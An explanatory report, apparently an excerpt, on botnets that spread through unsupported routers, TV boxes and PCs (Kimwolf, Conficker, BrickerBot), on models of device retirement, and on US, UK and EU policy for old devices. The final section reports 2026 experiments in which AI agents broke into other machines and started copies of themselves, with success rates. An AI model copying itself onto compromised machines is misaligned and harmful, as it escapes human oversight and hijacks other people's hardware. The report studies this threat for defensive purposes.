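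Four weeks later, Alex.Turing (2026) described another TV-box botnet, GreedyRat, in *Greedyrat Turns Android TV Boxes Into a Money-Printing Cloud Phone Farm*. XLab had been investigating it since July. GreedyRat puts six to eight bandwidth-selling programs on each box and also rents boxes out as virtual phones for fraud, according to ThreatRoundup's *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market* (2026). At least one route of infection was a box maker's own firmware update. As with Aisuru and the Totolink routers, the update channel did not protect devices once criminals could send malware through it.

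| Botnet or proxy network | Estimated devices | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BadBox 2.0 | more than 10 million | July 2025 |
| Kimwolf | more than 2 million | around January 1, 2026 |
| NetNut (Popa) | at least 2 million | July 2026 |
| XCPE | more than 1.3 million | November 2026 |
| GreedyRat | more than 450,000 on one account | September 2026 |

These figures can't be added up, because one box can belong to several networks at once. For example, Google found NetNut components made for BadBox 2.0, and boxes infected with XCPE routinely downloaded software from NetNut and other proxy companies. *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives a much lower figure for GreedyRat, just over 100,000 active devices a day. XLab separately collected 660,000 hardware addresses, which normally stay with a device for life, so the botnet has probably used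 several hundred thousand boxes over time.

GreedyRat may earn about $70,000 a month, or between 16 and 70 cents per box, depending on which count of boxes is right. At that rate, operators need a great many boxes and have little reason to care about losing any one of them.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the boxes in Kimwolf for late 2026. The most recent evidence is Krebs on Security's description of smaller pieces in November, which doesn't include the total number of boxes in them.

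### Are there fewer vulnerable boxes?

The number of vulnerable boxes has probably not fallen by much, and any decline is unlikely to come from the takedowns. Seizing servers took boxes away from particular operators, and the proxy companies' changes made many boxes harder to reach, but neither measure turned off the debugging tool on any box or got any unplugged.

Ordinary retirement is slow by comparison. There are no good figures for how long people keep a TV box, but suppose the average is five years and two million vulnerable boxes were in use when Kimwolf peaked. Owners would throw away about 1,100 a day at first, and 360,000 over the first year if nobody bought any more. Kimwolf's operators once regained two million devices in a couple of days.

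Synthient set up a web page where people could check whether their home IP address had appeared in Kimwolf, and told those whose address had appeared to destroy the box. Kimwolf's operators copied this advice word for word into the blockchain record that their malware read its instructions from, presumably as a joke. Synthient doesn't appear to have reported how many people followed the advice. Most owners probably never saw the page, since they had no reason to look for it while the box still played films.

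Sales matter more here than they do for discontinued routers, where the remaining stock eventually runs out. Google cut its ties with Videostrong and says it has fixed the weakness that let the company load malware when an owner first turned on a box. This could reduce the number of infected boxes that people buy, which would lower v in the model. Google's response also suggests that some of the boxes had passed its security tests, so choosing a certified product would not have protected every buyer. Choosing a well-known brand would not have protected every buyer either. Synthient found Videostrong's malware on boxes sold as MECOOL, which a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers had endorsed in 2023.

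Google has no certification to withdraw from uncertified boxes. As long as shops sell them with debugging switched on, new vulnerable boxes will keep replacing the ones owners throw away.

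## Conficker and unsupported personal computers

Kimwolf's operators kept rebuilding their botnet, so its size depended on their efforts as well as on what owners did with their TV boxes. The effect of owners' actions is easier to see with Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers starting in November 2008. Defenders cut it off from its operators within months, and the operators eventually abandoned it. The worm kept spreading by itself, and researchers recorded how slowly the infections disappeared.

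### A worm with nobody in charge

Shortly before Conficker appeared, Microsoft patched the flaw the worm used, but about a third of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then a second version could also spread through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords, so the patch alone no longer kept a computer safe. Conficker turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, which made it harder to remove.

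*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes the contest for control of the botnet. Every day the infected computers tried to contact 250 new domain names, which the worm generated by a formula. The operators could send instructions by registering any one of these names, so defenders had to block them all. Security researchers worked out the formula, and an alliance called the Conficker Working Group registered or blocked the names in advance. The operators responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day.

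The defenders made two mistakes in March 2009 that let the operators update part of the botnet. In April the updated computers began showing advertisements for fake antivirus software, which almost a million people bought. At a 2026 meeting of ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, law-enforcement representative Gabriel Andrews said one missed name is enough for criminals to regain control of a botnet like this. According to ICANN's *CPH DNS Abuse Comm Update* (2026), some companies that run domain endings still block hundreds of thousands of names from such cases, many of which probably no longer matter.

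The infected computers mostly reached servers run by the defenders. These servers, known as a sinkhole, recorded each contact but sent no instructions, and the computers stayed infected.

### Nearly six years of records

Asghari and colleagues analyzed the sinkhole's records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. For each country, they divided the average number of distinct internet addresses per hour by the number of broadband subscribers. A German household typically got a new address every day, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months, so a weekly count would have greatly overstated infections in Germany. The hourly average misses computers that are off at the time, but it works well for measuring how fast infections decline.

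They then fitted a curve with two parts to each country's figures:

Before the peak: bots(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

After the peak: bots(t) = He^(−δ(t − t_P))

In the first part, infections grow at rate r and level off towards a ceiling K as the worm runs out of vulnerable computers, with t₀ as the midpoint of the growth. In the second part, they fall from a height H at time t_P by a fixed weekly percentage set by δ. The curve fitted every country with an R² of at least 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit.

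The team also tried standard epidemic models, which fitted worse almost everywhere. They thought the constant rates in such models might hold for a few weeks but not for six years. That criticism also applies to the SIS model used earlier.

Infections peaked around the end of 2010 in most countries, two years after the patch came out. In the median country, the peak was about 0.1 percent of broadband subscribers, with a range from 0.01 percent to over 1 percent. The decline was slow:

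| Country | Decline per year | Time to halve | Left after ten years at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 23% | 2.7 years | 7% |
| Median | 37% | 1.5 years | 1% |
| Fast | over 50% | under 1 year | under 0.1% |

Nearly a million computers still had Conficker at the end of the study.

### National cleanup campaigns

By late 2011, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national programs for cleaning infected computers, and Finland had run a similar one since 2005. These programs typically collected data on infections, passed it to internet providers, and offered help to affected customers. Germany's program had a call center and a website with free removal tools.

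Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these programs sped up the decline. A comparison of decline rates in countries with and without the programs gave a p-value of 0.54, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time. Because so few countries ran a program, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it should have detected a large one. A separate study of the Dutch program, *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), found that the Netherlands cleaned up Conficker somewhat faster than average.

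Providers may have ignored the infections because Conficker was no longer doing anything. Two North American providers that did contact customers said that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected. This fits the experiment by Çetin and colleagues, in which emailing customers about Mirai made no detectable difference.

Ignoring the infections was a mistake, because a computer with Conficker was open to other malware. Asghari and colleagues compared their Conficker data with data from the sinkhole for GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet. Over six weeks, 15 percent of the IP addresses with GameoverZeus also appeared in the Conficker data. Changes in computers' IP addresses may have inflated that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still found an overlap of 6 percent.

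### Piracy and old versions of Windows

The study explains how many computers Conficker infected much better than how long they stayed infected. Countries where more people used Windows XP or Vista had higher peaks, as expected, since Conficker couldn't infect Windows 7. After adjusting for that, software piracy and a country's general level of digital development accounted for 78 percent of the remaining variation in peak infections. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy, probably in part because people with unlicensed Windows often turn off updates, fearing that an update will disable their copy. Countries with low digital development had peaks about 2.2 times as high as those with high development.

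Belarus had one of the higher peaks but the fastest decline of all 62 countries, so a high peak did not necessarily mean a slow decline. Piracy and poor digital development left countries with more infections to remove, but the study doesn't show that either made the infections last longer.

### Replacement, upgrades or cleaning?

An owner could get rid of Conficker by scrapping the computer, installing a newer version of Windows on it, or cleaning it. The sinkhole recorded only that a computer had stopped contacting it, so nobody can tell exactly how much of the decline came from each.

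Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's decline with the falling market share of XP and Vista. Countries that moved off the old versions faster tended to lose Conficker faster, but the correlation was weak (0.26). In many countries, infections fell more slowly than the market share. If owners of infected computers had replaced or upgraded them as often as everyone else, and some had also cleaned theirs, infections should have fallen faster than the market share. The researchers conclude that these owners were less likely than average to upgrade. New infections may also have offset some of the cleanup, and market share can fall just because other people buy new computers.

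The model gives a rough upper limit on the share of removals due to retirement. In the median country, infections fell by 37 percent a year, which corresponds to a removal rate of about 0.47 per year, or higher if new infections were still occurring. If computers last five years on average, retirement contributes 0.2 per year, which is at most about two-fifths of all removals. Upgrades and cleaning must then have accounted for most removals. In the slowest countries, where infections fell by 23 percent a year, retirement could account for up to three-quarters. Both limits are probably too high if infected computers belonged to people who replace them late.

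Dark Reading's *Conficker* likewise credits the decline to newer operating systems and better security tools, without saying how much each contributed.

The computers Conficker infected were unpatched only because nobody had installed the patch, which was free and available throughout. Microsoft also distributed a removal tool through Windows' automatic updates. Most of the routers and TV boxes described so far had no such help. Even with the patch and the tool, the number of Conficker infections took about a year and a half to halve. If infections ended only when computers were retired, halving them would take three and a half years, assuming the same average lifetime.

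### Old Windows worms today

If infections had kept falling by 37 percent a year after September 2014, about 600,000 computers would still have been infected a year later. Around that time DomainTools, which tracks internet domains, routinely saw over 700,000 infected addresses, which is fairly close and is the last reliable count. A 2019 press estimate gave about 500,000 computers, when the same rate of decline would have left only about 110,000. The source of that estimate is unclear, but if it is roughly right, the decline slowed sharply once the less persistent infections had gone.

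Since then the data have mostly been antivirus detections, which are hard to interpret. The security company Trend Micro detected Conficker more than 20,000 times a month in 2017. About three years later Bitdefender reported up to 150,000 detections a month, according to *After 12 Years, Malware’s puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die*. The number of infected computers probably hadn't grown. The two companies have different customers, and one infected computer can set off many detections.

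Conficker has lasted longest on computers that control machinery. Dragos (2026), an industrial security company, reports that Conficker and other old worms are still spreading in industrial networks, sometimes with dozens of infections at once. Nobody had cleaned these networks because nobody had looked for malware in them, and cleaning them now could interrupt production.

Other malware besides Conficker has outlasted its control system. Mozi, a botnet of routers and other embedded devices, was still spreading more than two years after an update in late 2023 that was meant to dismantle it. Sality, which infects Windows as Conficker does, may also outlast its control system. *Sality Botnet Linked to 11 Million IPs Disrupted After 23 Years* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that US and European authorities cut infected computers off from Sality's operator in September 2026, after 23 years. This doesn't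 remove Sality from the computers, nearly all of which must be newer than the ones it first infected.

Mass cleaning doesn't necessarily eliminate a worm either. In 2019 police seized the servers behind Retadup, a worm that spreads through USB drives. Antipov's *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили* (2026) reports that the operation cleaned 850,000 computers. In November 2026, Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* described the worm spreading again and installing other malware.

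### Windows 10 after October 2025

The largest group of computers now losing support runs Windows 10. Trebilcock and Morgan explain in *Windows 10 is now ending security support in October 2027* that regular support ended on October 14, 2025, and that owners have since received security updates only if they upgrade to Windows 11 or join the Extended Security Updates program.

Microsoft at first offered consumers one extra year of Windows 10 updates. On June 25, 2026, it added a second free year, so updates for enrolled home PCs now end on October 12, 2027. Businesses can pay for updates until October 2028, at a price that doubles every year. The consumer extension was easy to miss because Microsoft announced it in a note added to an existing blog post. Bissett (2026) admits in *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote* that even a website devoted to end-of-support dates left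 the old date on four of its pages for 76 days.

A Windows 10 PC not enrolled in the program is already a never-patched device, even though patches exist. On September 8, 2026, Microsoft released fixes for 966 flaws, including two that attackers were already exploiting. Some of these fixes are presumably for other products, but unenrolled PCs got none of the Windows 10 fixes.

About a quarter of the world's PCs still ran Windows 10 in mid-2026, according to an Ars Technica figure cited in *Microsoft Extends Free Windows 10 Security Updates to October 2027* (Mitchell, 2026). Windows runs on well over a billion devices, so this would be at least 250 million PCs. The number enrolled in the extended security updates doesn't seem to be public.

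Many owners can't upgrade to Windows 11, which requires a security chip that many older PCs lack and officially supports few processors made before about 2018. A shortage of memory chips is also raising the price of new PCs (James, 2026, *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*). Other owners prefer to keep Windows 10. In a poll of Windows Central readers, 68 percent said they would keep it through 2027 (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft keeps Windows 10 alive longer*), although people who read a website about Windows are not typical PC owners.

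Charging for updates seems to encourage people to upgrade. *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (Hale, 2026) attributes the recent switching mainly to the rising cost of staying on Windows 10. But a higher price can also lead owners to keep the PC and go without updates.

Suppose 250 million PCs ran Windows 10 in July 2026. If that number falls as fast as Conficker infections did in the median country, about 140 million will remain when consumer updates end in October 2027. If it falls only because PCs are retired, with an average lifetime of five years, about 195 million will remain. Some of these will be business PCs with another year of paid updates, but the rest will probably still outnumber the TV boxes in Kimwolf many times over.

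They will also be better protected than the TV boxes, because most sit behind a home router and Windows has its own firewall. Microsoft has said it will keep updating the built-in antivirus program on Windows 10 until October 2028, so some malware will still be removed for a year after consumer patching stops. The antivirus updates won't fix the underlying flaws, and malware can turn antivirus software off, as Conficker did.

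### Phones and neglected servers

Phones without security updates may outnumber unsupported PCs. Rough estimates for Android phones alone are about a billion, but these are often based on the Android version and can't show how many of the phones are still in daily use and how many are effectively retired, such as those left in a drawer with a flat battery.

Phones are also harder for worms to reach. Android keeps apps largely separate from one another, and mobile networks usually block unrequested connections from outside. Attackers more often get in through an app that the owner installs, such as the apps with hidden proxy software that helped Kimwolf spread. People carry their phones all day, so they are likely to notice when malware works the processor hard enough to drain the battery quickly or make the phone hot.

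Servers are far fewer than personal computers, but they are more powerful and much easier to reach because many have to accept connections from the internet. In April 2026, over 14,100 network gateways made by F5 were visible online while attackers were exploiting a critical flaw in that type of product, according to Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* page. The count includes all exposed systems, vulnerable or not, so some had presumably been patched. Organizations usually replace such equipment on a schedule, but a server whose administrator has left can run unmaintained for years.

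Some exposed servers already run AI models. Programs such as Ollama let people download a model and run it on their own hardware. If the owner leaves the program open to the internet without a password, strangers can send requests to the model at the owner's expense. Security companies have found many thousands of servers exposed in this way.

Being able to use someone's model doesn't necessarily let an outsider install software on their computer, so only some of these servers would be open to an AI replicator. The servers are also a poor example of abandoned hardware, because most people who run their own models set them up recently and often update the software to use newer models. The worrying servers are those that somebody set up for a short project and forgot.

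### More memory, more attention

Personal computers and servers matter for AI mainly because they have much more working memory than the devices in the earlier botnets. The last three rows of this table are rough ranges rather than survey results.

| Device | Typical working memory |
|---|---|
| Home router from the early 2010s | 32–128 megabytes |
| X96Q TV box | 1–2 gigabytes |
| Older Android phone | 2–6 gigabytes |
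| Windows 10 PC | 4–16 gigabytes |
| Server or PC set up to run AI models | 16 gigabytes to several hundred |

A PC with eight gigabytes of memory can hold a larger AI model than a TV box can, but nowhere near the largest ones. Graphics chips speed up inference considerably, but most Windows 10 PCs, especially office laptops, have only basic graphics built into the processor, with no memory of their own. Gaming PCs from the same period often have a separate graphics card with four to eight gigabytes of memory, but their owners are probably among the quickest to replace their hardware.

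PCs are also less dependable hosts for malware than routers because people sit at their screens and may notice problems. Someone whose PC becomes slow may run a virus scan, reinstall Windows or take it to a repair shop, but is unlikely to do any of this for a router. Many people also turn their PCs off at night, while routers run around the clock.

Conficker survived for years on PCs that people were presumably using, but it placed almost no load on them once it had lost its operators. An AI model uses several gigabytes of memory for as long as it is loaded, and on a PC without a graphics card it keeps the processor busy whenever it is producing output. An AI replicator on an old laptop would make the fan run and other programs stall, so the laptop's owner would have much more reason to do something about it than Conficker's victims had.

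## Retiring devices on purpose: destroyed routers, government orders and support laws

Conficker's victims replaced or cleaned their computers when it suited them. Devices can leave use much faster when an attacker destroys them or a government orders their removal. Lawmakers have mostly chosen a slower method. They regulate what companies may sell and leave alone the devices already in people's homes.

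### Three days in October 2023

On October 25, 2023, customers of one US internet provider began complaining online that their routers showed a steady red light and would not connect. Support staff told them they needed replacements. Black Lotus Labs found that malware had permanently disabled hundreds of thousands of the provider's routers within 72 hours. The lab did not name the provider, but Newsio's *Mystery malware destroys 600,000 routers from a single ISP during 72-hour span* (2024) identifies it as Windstream, which sells broadband under the name Kinetic.

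The researchers worked out what had happened mainly from Censys, a database of devices that answer on the open internet. Customers kept mentioning ActionTec routers, so the team found the providers with the most of them and compared each provider's numbers over a week. One had lost about 49 percent of its visible modems. Between October 27 and 28 alone, about 179,000 addresses with an ActionTec device disappeared from its network.

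The team then searched Lumen's traffic records for connections from that network and found a server distributing Chalubo, a remote-control program that criminals had used since at least 2018. The attackers had built one of its files on the morning the outage began.

The original estimate was more than 600,000 routers across two ActionTec models and one Sagemcom model (The Hacker News, 2024). That number is probably too high, though people still quote it. In June 2024 Black Lotus Labs changed it to "hundreds of thousands" and said the ActionTec routers were the main ones affected. Windstream may have caused the drop in other models while trying to limit the damage. The 179,000 figure is likely too low because it covers only one day.

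Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Black Lotus Labs has high confidence that they acted deliberately, and doesn't think a government was responsible. It never recovered the code that did the damage or found out how the attackers got in. It argued against an accident partly because a maker's faulty update would hit that maker's routers on many networks, whereas this event hit several models on a single network. The June correction weakens the claim that several models were hit, and a faulty update from the provider would also stay on one network. The Chalubo infections, with a file built that same morning, are better evidence of an attack.

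Much of Windstream's service area is rural. Black Lotus Labs warned that residents may have lost access to emergency services, farmers to crop monitoring during the harvest, and clinics to patients' records. These harms are undocumented. One subscriber, a parent of three in a household where both adults worked from home, put the family's losses at over $1,500.

Windstream sent affected customers new routers. At an average lifetime of seven and a half years, ordinary retirement would take more than five years to remove half of a provider's routers, and the attack removed about half in three days. Delivering the replacements must have taken longer, but a provider knows which customers have which router and can ship new ones without waiting for anyone to notice a problem. A provider could do the same in a planned replacement, and avoid the outage by sending the new router first.

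It isn't clear that the network ended up safer. If the attackers got in through a weak password or an exposed settings page, as Black Lotus Labs suspects, a replacement set up the same way would be just as easy to break into. The attack also had little effect on Chalubo. The team counted over 330,000 infected addresses worldwide in a 30-day period that October, and only one of about 45 control panels took part in the destruction. Chalubo was still very active in early 2024.

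### BrickerBot

Unlike the Windstream attackers, the creator of the BrickerBot malware explained his motives at length. Using the name Janit0r, he said he was disabling insecure devices so that botnets like Mirai could not use them. The security company Radware discovered BrickerBot in the spring of 2017 and recorded 1,895 attacks on its decoy device in four days. The malware looked for devices with factory passwords, as Mirai did, and left many of its targets unable to start or connect.

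In April 2017 Janit0r told the news site Bleeping Computer that he had disabled more than two million devices. When he announced his retirement that December, he claimed more than ten million. Nobody has confirmed either number, but he did take credit for real outages, including one in the summer of 2017 that affected about 60,000 modems in India. Black Lotus Labs seems to have given his total little weight. In its report on the 2023 attack, it could not recall an earlier attack that had forced hundreds of thousands of devices to be replaced, and the only precedent it named was AcidRain, which preceded a military invasion.

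Janit0r argued that everyone else had failed to act. The owner of a hijacked camera usually loses nothing, the maker has already been paid, and the people whose websites go down can't do anything about the camera. Disabling it gives the owner a reason to replace it and, if it is under warranty, leaves the maker with the cost. He said his program first tried to secure a device and disabled it only if that failed. He called the project "Internet Chemotherapy", after a treatment that does harm, but less than the disease.

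Insecure devices are a real problem, but destroying them makes the owners pay most of the cost of the manufacturers' mistakes. Older devices are out of warranty, so their owners must pay to replace them. Malware that finds devices by their passwords also can't distinguish a spare camera from a router that someone relies on to call an ambulance. When modems supplied by Sierra Tel, a small California phone company, stopped working in April 2017, customers waited up to two weeks for a working one. Breaking into other people's devices is also a crime in most countries, whatever the motive.

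Then there is the question of what owners buy next. Suppose a vigilante destroys vulnerable devices at a rate κ per year, on top of ordinary retirement at rate μ, and every owner buys a replacement. With P for the vulnerable pool, and N and v as in the earlier model:

dP/dt = v(μN + κP) − (μ + κ)P

The first term is the vulnerable devices people buy, and the second is the ones that leave. The pool settles where the two are equal:

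P/N = vμ/(μ + κ(1 − v))

The table assumes that devices last five years on average (μ = 0.2) and that a vigilante reaches each vulnerable one about once a year (κ = 1).

| Replacements that are vulnerable | Pool without destruction | Pool with destruction | Destroyed per year, per 100 devices in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 60 |
| 50% | 50% | 14% | 14 |
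| 10% | 10% | 2% | 2 |

If every replacement is as vulnerable as the device it replaces, destruction never shrinks the pool of vulnerable devices. If nine in ten replacements are vulnerable, the vigilante has to destroy 60 devices a year for every 100 in use to keep the pool one-third smaller. Destruction works well only when shops sell mostly safe products, and in that case the pool would shrink without it, though much more slowly. Once nobody sells vulnerable devices, the vigilante would cut the pool to a tenth of its size in about two years, while ordinary retirement would take 11.5 years.

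BrickerBot destroyed devices when most cheap cameras and routers were still vulnerable, which is the worst time for this approach. In the winter after Janit0r retired, Mirai was still infecting customers of the provider that Çetin and colleagues studied.

### An order to unplug

A government can lawfully force the retirement of equipment it owns. On February 5, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a directive, BOD 26-02, on old "edge devices" in civilian federal agencies. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) defines these as routers, firewalls and similar equipment between an organization's network and the internet.

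Agencies had to install any available updates immediately. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* gives the later steps as periods of months, and Nucleus Security converts them into dates:

- May 5, 2026: report which devices on CISA's list of unsupported products the agency has
- February 5, 2027: remove devices that have already passed their end-of-support date
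- August 5, 2027: replace the remaining unsupported edge devices
- February 5, 2028: have a continuing process for finding devices before they lose support

According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate*, the directive also covers equipment that contractors manage or host for an agency. It does not bind companies, state governments or households, although CISA urges other organizations to follow it.

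In the model, this raises the retirement rate μ in the most useful way, because a deadline removes the devices that a few owners would otherwise keep for decades. The requirement to buy supported equipment also keeps v low for the replacements, at least until their own support ends.

As of early December 2026, the reporting deadline is seven months past and the first removal deadline is two months away. There seems to be no public count of devices removed. Outsiders also can't easily check progress, because CISA had not released its list of unsupported products when Decipher's *US Gov Directive Cracks Down on Unsupported Edge Devices* (2026) described it.

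The agencies have done poorly on a related task. The White House budget office had separately told them to complete an inventory of their connected devices by September 2024. *Internet of Things* (2026), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, found that two years after that deadline, only 15 of 22 agencies had made one, and only seven were keeping a complete inventory up to date. The agencies blamed technical limits, a lack of resources and competing priorities. Those inventories cover sensors and building controls more than routers and firewalls, so agencies may do better under the CISA directive. But they can't remove devices they don't know they have, and forgotten firewalls are the most likely to have lost support years ago.

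CISA covers patching in a separate directive, BOD 26-04, which it issued on June 10. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA tied the directive partly to AI, which is increasing the number of known flaws and shortening the time agencies have to fix them. Discovering more flaws also makes unsupported equipment more dangerous, since each new flaw found in it stays unpatched.

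### The American restriction on foreign-made routers

For households, the US government has restricted sales instead. Companies need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before they may import or sell most electronic devices. On March 23, 2026, the commission added all foreign-made consumer routers to its "Covered List" of equipment considered a national security risk, so new models can no longer get that approval. According to the FCC (2026) fact sheet, people can keep using the routers they own and shops can keep selling models approved earlier.

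The restriction is written very broadly. The security determination attached to the FCC (2026) notice counts a router as foreign if any major stage of production, including design, took place abroad. Hively (2026) is headlined *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*. But companies can apply for a "Conditional Approval" from the defense or homeland security departments, and several have received one. *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Asus can introduce new foreign-made models until March 6, 2028. It also lists Comtrend and Husqvarna as approved and TP-Link as the notable exception. Zyxel and EnGenius have since received approvals too, according to Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*.

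Internet providers have their own exemptions. Law360's *FCC Grants ISP Biz Waiver On Router Hardware For 1 Year* reports that cable companies received permission to modify foreign-made routers, after AT&T received similar permission.

In the model, the restriction could only change v, the share of new devices that are vulnerable. It applies to routers based on where companies make them, which doesn't directly determine how long they get updates. The determination cites Volt Typhoon, but that group's KV botnet ran largely on discontinued equipment from Cisco and Netgear, both American brands. A router made entirely in the United States would be just as useful to the hackers ten years after its last update.

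Restricting new models may even make the problem slightly worse. Because existing models stay on sale and new ones need special permission, companies have a reason to keep selling old designs. Someone who buys a router in 2028 could get one whose support has nearly run out. Also, if new models become scarcer or more expensive, some owners will keep their old routers longer, which lowers μ.

The listing nearly had a much worse side effect, which was to block security patches for foreign-made routers already in use. Most routers in American homes are foreign-made. Under rules that the FCC adopted in October 2025, makers may not change equipment on the Covered List, and a security update counts as a change. The FCC waived this rule for routers on the day of the listing. In May it extended the waiver to at least January 1, 2029 (FCC, *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and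 Expansion of Waiver*, 2026), and its engineering office plans to recommend a permanent exemption. If the waiver lapsed without one, tens of millions of routers would immediately become never-patched devices, including newly bought ones.

### British and European rules for new products

Britain's rules are narrower and already in force. Since April 29, 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has required makers of consumer connected products to do the following:

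- give each unit its own password or have the buyer set one
- publish a way to report security flaws
- state the date until which the product will get security updates

The law sets no minimum for that last date. A maker can comply by promising very little, as long as it says so.

The password rule lowers v for malware that spreads the way Mirai first did. A unique password still works after support ends, whereas protection that depends on updates weakens once someone finds a new flaw. The rule does nothing about software flaws, and it arguably misses TV boxes like those in Kimwolf, whose debugging tool requires no password. Publishing the date support ends might persuade some buyers to choose a product with longer support, or remind them to replace theirs on time, but both effects are probably small.

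The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in December 2024, goes much further. Under its timetable, makers' duty to report actively exploited flaws starts on September 11, 2026. The main duties, which matter most for old devices, start on December 11, 2027, still a year away as of December 2026.

From that date, companies may not sell a connected product with known exploitable flaws or insecure default settings. They must fix flaws throughout a support period and tell buyers the month and year when it ends. The period must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product, and it must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. A regulator could reasonably ask for seven or eight years for a router.

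The act therefore lowers v and adds patching for as long as support lasts. It doesn't raise the retirement rate, because it doesn't require anyone to unplug a device. Its main duties also don't apply to products that makers put on the market before December 11, 2027, unless the makers substantially modify them later. The reporting duty does cover these older products, but a report does little for the owner if the maker never fixes the flaw.

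### How long the old stock lasts

Suppose router sales are steady and people keep a router for seven and a half years on average, with the same chance of retiring it each year. Suppose also that routers sold before December 2027 get three years of updates after purchase, and those sold later get exactly five.

| Date | Routers in use that predate the law | All routers in use that are past support |
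|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 100% | 67% |
| December 2030 | 67% | 67% |
| December 2032 | 51% | 51% |
| December 2037 | 26% | 51% |
| December 2042 | 14% | 51% |

For the first three years, the law doesn't change the share of routers without updates, because the routers it covers would have been getting updates without it. The improvement comes between the third and fifth years, when buyers get the two extra years of support. It stops after that because routers sold under the law begin to pass their own end-of-support dates, replacing the pre-2027 routers that go out of use. The number of pre-2027 routers doesn't fall to a tenth of its original size until 2045.

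This calculation slightly understates the law's benefit. An unsupported router from 2028 should be safer than one from 2018, because it will have started out with no known exploitable flaws and better default settings. Some makers will also support routers for longer than five years. The final 51 percent depends only on how long support lasts compared with how long people keep the router, so it would be 37 percent with seven and a half years of support and 26 percent with ten.

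The British password rule has been in force for about two years and seven months. On the same assumptions, roughly 71 percent of the routers in use in Britain when it took effect are still in use.

### Should anyone be made to throw out a working router?

A government that wanted faster results could extend the federal approach to homes and require owners, or the providers that supply the routers, to retire them when support ends. In a country with 100 million routers, replacing them after five years instead of seven and a half would raise annual purchases from 13.3 million to 20 million. If each router costs $80 and weighs half a kilogram, the extra 6.7 million would cost about $530 million and produce around 3,300 metric tons of waste a year.

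Waste is a weaker objection to replacing old routers than the cost to their owners. The United Nations estimates that the world threw away about 62 million metric tons of electronics in 2022, and routers are small, so they would add little. Weight understates the harm, because manufacturing does most of a small device's environmental damage, but probably not by enough to change that conclusion. The people with the oldest routers are often the least able to afford new ones, and they would mostly be paying to protect others.

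Shirvani and Ghasemshirazi (2024), in *Towards Sustainable IoT*, have the opposite worry, that people get rid of connected devices too soon. They blame fashion, poor security, and owners who replace a product because they can't work out what is wrong with it, but they don't measure how often early replacement happens. Their concern is largely with different products from the ten-year-old routers found in botnets. Someone might replace a smartwatch because a nicer one came out, but hardly anyone replaces a router for that reason.

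They propose that when a maker stops supporting a device, another organization should be able to take over its updates, which would help old routers too. In the model, this restores patching without anyone having to buy anything. It also costs less, because one team can fix a flaw for every unit of a product, while retirement means paying for each unit separately.

Open firmware already does this for some routers. OpenWrt, the best-known project, has published free software that owners can install in place of the maker's for about 20 years. But it has dropped many of the oldest routers because they have too little memory, and the makers of some wireless chips don't publish what volunteers need to support them. Open firmware also has flaws, and the C0XMO botnet spreads through one in DD-WRT, another replacement system for routers. Owners who have never installed a patch are also unlikely to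 replace the whole operating system.

The option would be much more useful if it arrived automatically. A maker could publish its code when support ends and let a trusted group send updates through the existing channel. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act encourages makers to consider releasing the code, but doesn't require it. Handing over the update channel is risky, because a group that ran it badly could leave devices less safe than if they got no updates. Attackers who broke into Totolink's update server used it to add the company's routers to Aisuru.

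Longer support has a similar weakness. Makers sometimes leave known flaws unfixed in models they still support, as Tay and colleagues found, and a company that goes out of business can't fix any.

Forced retirement makes the most sense for routers that belong to internet providers, which can replace them without an outage and spread the cost across all their customers. It is harder to justify for routers that households bought themselves. Offering those households a discount on a new router, or having their provider block outside access to the old one, would get much of the benefit without cutting off anyone's internet connection.

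## Experiments in which AI models copied themselves to other machines

People wrote the malware for every botnet described so far, and many also needed people to keep finding new devices to infect. An AI replicator would do this work itself. It would also need far more from each machine than Mirai did, because each copy has to include the weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model), which often take up several gigabytes. The replicator must then get inference working, which means running the model to produce output.

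In experiments in 2026, AI models broke into computers and started working copies of themselves there. A mid-sized model also ran on the kind of TV boxes that Kimwolf infected. None of the experiments produced a replicator that could run entirely on cheap household devices.

### Copies on powerful machines

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its study in May. Palisade told AI agents (models that can run commands on a computer and react to the results) to break into another machine, install a model there and start it, so that the new copy could attack the next machine. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B each succeeded in 33 percent, and the older Qwen 3.5-122B succeeded in 6 to 19 percent.

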